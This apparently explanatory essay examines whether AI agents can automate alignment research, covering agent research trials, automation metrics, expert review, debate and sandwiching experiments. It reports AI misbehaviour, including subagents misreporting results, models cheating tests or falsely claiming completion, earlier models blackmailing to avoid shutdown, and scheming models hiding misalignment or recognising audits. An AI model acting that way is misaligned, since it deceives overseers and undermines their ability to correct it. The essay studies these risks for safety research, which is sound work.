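One question came from the UK's AI Security Institute and was about a model's persona, the fairly stable character it shows across conversations. Personas affect safety in ways such as how readily a model reward hacks. If developers train a model to be more cheerful, they can subtract its old weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the new ones and treat the difference as a direction towards cheerfulness. The agent had to find out whether such directions could be used to measure and control each trait of a persona separately, and whether adjusting the weights along them changed some behaviour the agent hadn't trained.

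The other question, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly. It could look inside the model, but it did not have the correct answers for the new data.

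Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting GPUs, and web access. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed the finished paper against the conference's criteria, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Of the eleven collaborators who had predicted what would go wrong, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

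### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 (reject) and the table paper a 1 (strong reject).

The persona agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured each mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this potentially circular, because training a model on cheerful text makes it use cheerful words anyway. The agent also compared its method with a rival method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. Once both had the same training budget, the agent's method was no better, which overturned the paper's main claim. Africa did find one result significant, namely that a model could pick up a misaligned model's style without giving very misaligned answers.

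The table agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours and then argued that no alarm of the required kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, accepted the negative results because he knew from experience that the signals it had tried don't work. But he objected that a few failures didn't show that nothing could succeed. The agent's substitute, which didn't use the model's internals, closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones.

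Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' initial ones, but went wrong when early tests failed. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first and dropped it after a small, inconclusive experiment, and so worked down to its least interesting one.

The agents received plenty of criticism. The AI reviews included many of the authors' objections, such as the one about the hand-picked traits, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. A good supervisor would have told them which objection required starting again.

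Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better AI researchers. But two bad papers aren't enough to rule out that the reviewer simply rejects everything. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both wrote papers over the page limit, which the conference would have rejected without review. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the mistake each time. Without a numerical score to raise, the agents may have had less reason to cheat than in Anthropic's experiments.

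### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of two cases

The failures might have been specific to Opus 4.8 or to the software that ran it, which crashed and reset the agent's session 14 times during the table project. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated that project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test its best candidate properly. It found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial ones, and it honestly reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

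Three runs on two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on a third of such questions, they would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones 44% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. But his main criticisms were specific, and the AI reviews included several of them too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

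A more serious limitation is that no human researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day limit. The original authors had months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers mostly criticized the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a good answer about computing power, but a person with six days might also have found no positive results. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had made no progress.

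The study shows that a capable agent can complete every technical step of a project and still not produce useful research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, similarly describes agents as doing best on huge but straightforward engineering projects, and often failing when a task needs new ideas or when they give up too soon. It's less clear how much human help would have rescued the two projects. An hour's advice on the first day might have been enough, but nobody tried this.

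### How the companies measure automation

OpenAI's data give some idea of how much human help agents get in practice. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

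Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a complete change of plan, so this figure doesn't measure how much expertise people supplied. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include much of the open-ended work. The tasks were also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and agents needed more steering as tasks got more complex.

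OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Between January and August 2026, agents did more of every type, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text they produced. That small share fits OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of planning's importance, because a short plan can determine months of work.

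Anthropic's index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without people, identifying the problem itself and then developing, testing and deploying a solution. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5.

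Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, grouped into 542 categories of varying detail, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). One Claude model investigated how staff did each kind of task and another assigned the level. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26% is too high. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might let them check the figure. But even an accurate 26% wouldn't show how much the supervision mattered, because by this definition Claude could "lead" a project that a supervisor saved from a dead end in ten minutes.

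Staff surveys aren't clearly better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

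METR later examined Anthropic from the inside, between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. This is better evidence that AI speeds up research than that AI can do research without humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar objection to *When AI builds itself*. According to Tom's Hardware, he called it a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

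Anthropic has a commercial interest in reducing human direction of AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus for the company's planned share sale to mean that its core business plan is to close the loop, with AI improving AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic said in an amended filing that future models might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but admitted that it hadn't always noticed past accelerations immediately. Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

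### Can models choose the next step?

Anthropic says people are still better at picking problems worth working on, deciding which results to believe and recognising dead ends. These skills, along with predicting which ideas will work, are parts of research taste. The agents in the shadow evaluations were clearly bad at telling whether an approach was a dead end.

Anthropic tested a small part of research taste, choosing the next step, using its researchers' sessions with Claude. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. For each one, it showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, released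 about five months later, 64% of the time.

With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the improvement doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. If a researcher makes a poor choice one time in ten, a model could beat her on most of those choices and still do worse on the other 90%. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the test as a way to compare models over time.

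It also argues that a lack of taste may not hold AI back much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. This may well be true of making models more capable. But when agents in the shadow evaluations saw what broke, they responded by claiming less.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

Human taste may be less reliable than researchers think. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) built on an earlier study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas above human experts' ideas. The new study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, without revealing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, could change experimental details but not the core method, and each wrote a short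 paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion, which shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas when judging only written proposals. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

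The way the agent produced its ideas may partly explain this. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. It ran no experiments in these steps, so the process could favour ideas that merely sounded promising, much as Wentworth would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, and a newer one might do better.

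The experts' scores for individual ideas before the experiment mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting even tended to seem less exciting once someone had tried them. Experts may judge a stranger's proposal less well than researchers judge ideas they know well, but the weak correlation supports the suggestion by Wen and colleagues that trying many ideas may work as well as choosing carefully among them.

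Now that agents can do the engineering, trying an idea takes much less skilled labour than the 103 hours it took in this study. Predicting which ideas will work therefore matters less, provided someone can interpret the results correctly. Si and colleagues suggest using experimental results to choose later ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations could do this, but they drew the wrong conclusions from small experiments. For now, people probably add more by interpreting experimental results than by predicting them.

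### Does this apply to alignment research?

Most of this evidence concerns AI research in general, but some concerns safety. The persona question was about alignment, and the agent did slightly better on it than on the other question, though still not well enough. Safety was also one of the seven topics in the study by Si and colleagues, but its six projects are too few to analyse separately.

The engineering results should carry over well to alignment research, because alignment experiments use the same code, models and machines. Anthropic's figures are limited evidence of this. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. If that week was typical, Anthropic's safety work relies on AI more than its other research does, as measured by computing power.

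The need for judgement should carry over to alignment research, and may be greater there. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that alignment contains more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, agents will more often have to decide for themselves what a result means. The table agent's mistake of concluding too much from a few failures would also be more dangerous. If an agent checked a model for hidden aims in a few places and concluded that it had none, a developer might release the model on that basis.

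None of these studies tested conceptual alignment research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a system much smarter than people is honest. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. That is plausible for experiments, but OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks, which someone has to define.

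## Would expert reviewers catch the errors that matter?

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations could see what was wrong with the agents' papers, so the mistakes did no harm. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that experts would miss, and argued in May 2026 that specialists, like agents, cannot reliably judge some alignment tasks. If they are right, automating alignment research is riskier than Leike hopes, but expert review also gives less protection than Wentworth's argument about ignorant clients might suggest.

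The concern is that people and agents might honestly do their best, build a convincing case that the next model is safe, and be wrong. The argument leaves out sabotage by assuming that the agents aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, though an agent may still occasionally cheat on a task. It also leaves out research that everyone knows has failed, since a developer could then hold the model back.

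### Judging whether the next model is safe

The research on each new model has to end in a calibrated overall safety assessment, so if developers put the risk of dangerous misalignment at 5% for each of a hundred models, about five should be dangerously misaligned. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. If the new model will do alignment research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

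The assessment has to rely on proxies, and it can be hard to tell what they imply. Suppose researchers train a small model to lie, then build a probe (a tool that reads a model's internal state) that detects the lies. When they use the probe on a much larger model that nobody trained to lie, it detects nothing. A reviewer has to decide how reassuring this result is without a known answer to check against.

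A task is hard to supervise when experts' judgement of it is systematically wrong. On an ordinary fuzzy task, experts may disagree, but their mistakes partly cancel out. If nine reviewers are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But if the question is so misleading that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

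Whole fields have made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Even if every study is sound, someone has to combine the results. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten studies has a 20% chance of wrongly indicating that it is safe. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million times (0.2¹⁰).

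Now suppose all ten studies assume that a model's behaviour comes from a persona it learned in training, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false in a way that leads every study to find no problem with the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, nearly half a million times higher. The table shows how little it helps to add more studies.

| Number of studies | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, with a 5% risk of a shared false assumption |
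|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00001% |

A fourth study would add almost nothing to the first three. Cutting the risk that their shared assumption is false from 5% to 1% would help more than running a thousand more studies that rely on it.

The same mistake distorts the final assessment. Suppose the developer initially gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model would pass every study. After ten passes, a developer who treated the studies as independent would put the risk at about one in 90 million. One who allowed for the shared assumption would put it at about one in 180. A sensible developer would suspect that the first figure was too low, but still wouldn't know whether the right one was one in 180 or one in 18.

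Some shared assumptions are easy to find, for instance when two studies use the same probe. Reviewers won't find others by comparing studies in pairs. Suppose someone tosses a penny and a dime, and there are three claims about the result: the penny landed heads, the dime landed heads, and the coins match. Learning whether one claim is true doesn't help you guess either of the others, but once you know about two, you can work out the third. New connections can also appear suddenly. If a model learned to influence its own training, all the studies that had assumed it couldn't would fail together.

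A developer could avoid some of this by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with a probability attached to each claim. These should help with connections that somebody has already thought of.

### When expert intuition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed on when experts' judgement is reliable. Experts develop reliable intuitions if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

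Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. But when Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well in officer training, and he still felt sure after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

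Some alignment work meets these conditions reasonably well. A researcher who reads transcripts for sycophancy sees many examples and can often check whether the model abandoned a correct answer. But someone predicting whether a far more capable future model will scheme has no past cases to learn from, and may get no feedback until it is too late to use it.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a specialist with a deserved reputation for finding reward hacking might be asked whether the next model is safe, and she and her employer might not notice that this question is outside her expertise.

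Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A model that behaved well only in tests could mislead its reviewers in a similar way, because every test it passed would make them more confident in their methods. People also tend to be overconfident when their evidence is flimsy and redundant, as it would be if ten studies shared the same untested assumption.

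Their article is about intuition, but safety reviewers can calculate, argue and take their time. This should help, but they still have to decide how far evidence about one model applies to another. Simple formulas often do better than experts when cues are weak. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63 and experts in eight. But building such a formula requires a reliable measure of the outcome and a set of similar cases, and nobody has a set of superhuman AIs already known to be safe or dangerous.

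### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

All of this also applies to research by people. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research by AI may be harder to find.

They start with optimisation pressure, which also worried Wentworth. Agents trained to please human judges learn to avoid the errors that judges notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors, reviewers could spot 80 of them, and training removes 90% of those 80. That leaves 28 errors, so the research is better, but reviewers can't spot 20 of them. Human researchers want approval too, but training pushes an agent towards it much harder.

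Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, like the file name that gives away the purpose of a test. Others would be harder to spot. Language models can infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from wording that looks ordinary to a human reviewer.

Agents' mistakes are also likely to be more correlated, because copies of a model share the same weights and training. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some evidence that different AI systems also tend to miss some of the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so combining systems helped a lot. But if GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Refine.ink had missed errors independently, those four alone would have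 caught about 97.

All seven were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something a paper needed, such as the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. This is worrying for alignment because an audit that doesn't test for some kind of bad behaviour has the same sort of gap. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but he tested no human reviewers. He also didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors partly by flagging more problems overall.

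The volume of AI research also makes errors harder to catch. Ten studies form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Reviewers in a hurry will miss more. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Finally, a method for aligning superhuman AI might depend on arguments that nobody can follow, in which case expertise wouldn't help much. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. A developer could refuse to rely on such arguments, but it might then have no solution.

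Any of these errors would spread further if agents also designed their own measures. A flaw in a measure like PGR would affect every later study that used it.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure it, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research "could" contain more errors than equivalent human research. They cite high rates of bad behaviour in current models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

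Human research isn't a very high standard to beat, either. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. More than half were in mathematics and formulas, which are among the most clear-cut parts of research. The count doesn't show how many of the mistakes change a paper's conclusions, but it makes it hard to believe that expert review catches nearly everything.

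### When correction comes too late

Science can progress despite poor judgement because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but little more than a third of the repeats found one. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, but many of these results were much less secure than they had seemed, and the papers had passed expert review.

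Psychologists could at least repeat the experiments. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why alignment researchers may not be able to. The most direct way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to patients, who may die if it fails, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Capabilities researchers face the same choice, but they have safer steps in between. A company could have an AI trade with imaginary money, then with a small real account, and risk losing only that account. There may be no similarly safe way to find out what a superhuman system would do if it could take control.

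The ten faults in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* all have benchmarks. A fault without one would be the hardest to correct, because someone would first have to notice it. Users will notice flattery sooner or later, but if a model hides its aims well, the first sign of the fault could be the damage it does.

How much this matters depends on how suddenly models change. One reader of the institute's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the gaps between models get smaller as releases become more frequent. If that continues, developers will be able to partly test the methods they plan to use on the next model by using them on the current one.

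### Correcting each model after the last

Leike's optimism rests largely on this kind of correction. In 2025 he was nervous enough about misalignment to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. Sonnet 3.7 was hacking its test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. Most models from early that year would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic added some fairly simple training data, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards agentic misalignment, which includes blackmail, fell to almost zero. He expects developers to keep adapting their safeguards in small steps as models improve.

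This is good evidence that developers can make serious mistakes in alignment and recover from them, but people could read what those models did and see that it was wrong. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) points out that the misaligned models so far have been easy to catch. Their written reasoning revealed their bad intentions, and they misbehaved in staged scenarios. He expects later models to hide misalignment better.

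Leike's evidence of improvement also relies on a proxy, mainly scores from automated audits. A model that got better at recognising audits could produce the same falling scores. Leike's best guess, based partly on inspecting the models' internals, is that this explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

He also suggests asking agents to replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose lucky results and careless slips. But copies of one agent would probably repeat any mistake caused by a shared assumption, so the replications would look like the lower rows of the table.

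### Training on easier tasks and improving oversight

Developers could also train agents on tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design a new experiment to find out whether a model is honest. Both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do, and people can check the predictions against the test results.

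The weakness is that an agent trained this way learns to predict the results of the tests, even if the tests don't really measure honesty. Developers also can't check whether this skill carried over to a new experiment unless they can judge that experiment, which was the original difficulty. They would need a better way to judge it, or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill carries over.

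Hubinger proposes studying generalisation in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Since the researchers built in the fault, they know what a good method should find. Working with these models could also give reviewers the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, which makes it more promising than asking experts to be careful. But reviewers could learn the wrong lessons if real misalignment looks very different from the kind researchers build.

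Better oversight methods, such as debates between AIs, would break a hard judgement into easier ones. This can help even if some of the smaller judgements remain difficult, as long as people make them more reliably than the original one. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about combining the smaller judgements. In most existing methods this is straightforward, as with the steps of a proof, but a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors may be correlated. Someone would still have to do the calculation for the ten studies without knowing that the risk of a false assumption was 5%.

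They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what it found. They would score these by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers would then have fewer studies to read and fewer connections to trace. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the condensed version could reproduce their conclusions perfectly and still be wrong.

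### More experts, different experts or slower deployment?

Bowkis and colleagues mainly call for research on how to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. Until that research succeeds, a developer that takes their argument seriously could hire more experts, look for different ones, or deploy its models more slowly.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind would help with the volume of research, because each could spend longer on a study. It would help much less with shared assumptions. In the ten-study example, a hundred extra reviewers who all accepted the assumption would not reduce the 5% risk.

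One reviewer with good reason to doubt the assumption could be more useful than all the reviewers who share it. She might be an alignment researcher with a different theory of how models work, or a forecaster used to combining estimates that depend on one another. Reviewers can also try to come up with such doubts themselves. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they tend to suppress once their organisation has committed to a plan. But someone still has to tell serious objections from poor ones, so an outsider's view is most useful when she also knows the subject.

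There is also a case for keeping some specialists in research instead of making them all reviewers. Hubinger favours automating alignment research, but argues that people who stop working on the hardest problems won't know what they are asking agents to do and can't give useful feedback on the results.

Slower deployment helps if developers learn from the delay. They could release a model for limited uses first, keep the next one only slightly more capable, and look for behaviour they had assessed as unlikely. Reviewers would then discover their mistakes sooner. This works less well against a model that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. A developer that delayed such a model for a year to run ten more studies would be no safer if those studies relied on the same false assumption as before.

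## Can people without expertise check AI systems if they have AI help?

Leike expects AI assistance to reduce how much a reviewer needs to know. If it does, a developer without enough specialists could have non-specialists do much of the checking. Researchers have tested this since 2022, at first with exam questions and short stories, and later with models with a planted fault.

### Sandwiching

If nobody can judge an AI's answers, nobody can tell whether a new way of checking them works. In 2021, Cotra suggested testing such methods on tasks where a model does better than most people but worse than experts. This is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The non-experts are then in roughly the position everyone would be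 in with a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell how well they did.

A simple measure of the result, similar to PGR, is the share of the score gap between unaided non-experts and experts that the help closes. If non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with help, and experts score 90%, the help closes half the gap.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind at Anthropic. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. An expert on this second task was someone with time to read the story. Both groups could question a chatbot however they liked.

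With the chatbot's help, average scores rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories. Published estimates of expert scores are 90% and 93.5%, so the help closed about 55% and 63% of the gaps to expert performance. Participants did well when they asked the chatbot for specific facts before asking for an answer, or when they asked it separately whether each option was true or false, to check for contradictions.

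These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had done better alone than the model did. The experiment's design required participants who did worse than the model, but the exclusions made assistance look more useful than it would be for a more mixed group. Participants' confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Their combined votes on exam questions were wrong about one time in five even at the highest confidence the scale allowed.

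### Checking or deferring?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's. With this strategy, a person and a model together can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never catches a mistake by reasoning about it. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

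Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because most people would know little about these subjects. In one, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each. They knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually right, and they had instructions based on the strategies that had worked in 2022. They scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% if they had just accepted its answers.

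In the other experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got a GPT-4-written list of points to investigate. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten more people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%.

The table compares these results with those from 2022. Recchia and colleagues used questions whose answers experts had verified, so the table uses an assumed expert score of 100%.

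| Task | Without AI | AI alone | People with AI | Expert | Gap closed by people with AI | Gap closed by accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (2022) | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% | 55% | 26% |
| Timed stories (2022) | 49% | 67% | 77% | 93.5% | 63% | 41% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, chat only (2025) | 55% | 75% | 71% | 100% | 36% | 44% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, web research (2025) | 73% | 75% | 74% | 100% | 4% | 7% |

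The last column matters because a reviewer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. In both 2025 experiments, people who tried to check the model did slightly worse than if they had trusted it completely. This seems to be common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

The freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion look sounder. Someone reviewing an agent's finding that a model is safe would be in the same position, because she would know the conclusion before she started and much of the supporting detail would be accurate.

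In the first experiment, a simple measure helped participants do better on the questions the model had got wrong. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. The difference in overall scores between the two halves could have been due to chance.

The differences between people were larger than any effect of AI help. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had it, while two others scored near the bottom. Ten people are too few to show why, but a developer might gain more by identifying good reviewers than by giving average ones a better assistant. Better assistance could still change this, since experts thought only about 40% of the points on GPT-4's lists were likely to help a non-expert, and newer models could probably write better ones.

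### Debates between AIs

Presenting arguments for both sides is a simple form of debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. This should work if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and a judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

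*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best results so far. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for a naive baseline, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Debate closed 70% of the gap between the human baseline and a fully informed judge, assuming that judge would score 100%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But in consultancy, where judges hear from a single adviser, a stronger adviser made them less accurate because they agreed with it more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which many of the judges' mistakes came from an adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

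The debaters in that study had read a story that the judges hadn't, so the judges could learn facts from a debate as well as hear arguments. But someone reviewing alignment research can usually read all of it and may still not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, included tasks where no text was hidden from the judges, though all the judges were AI models. On those tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

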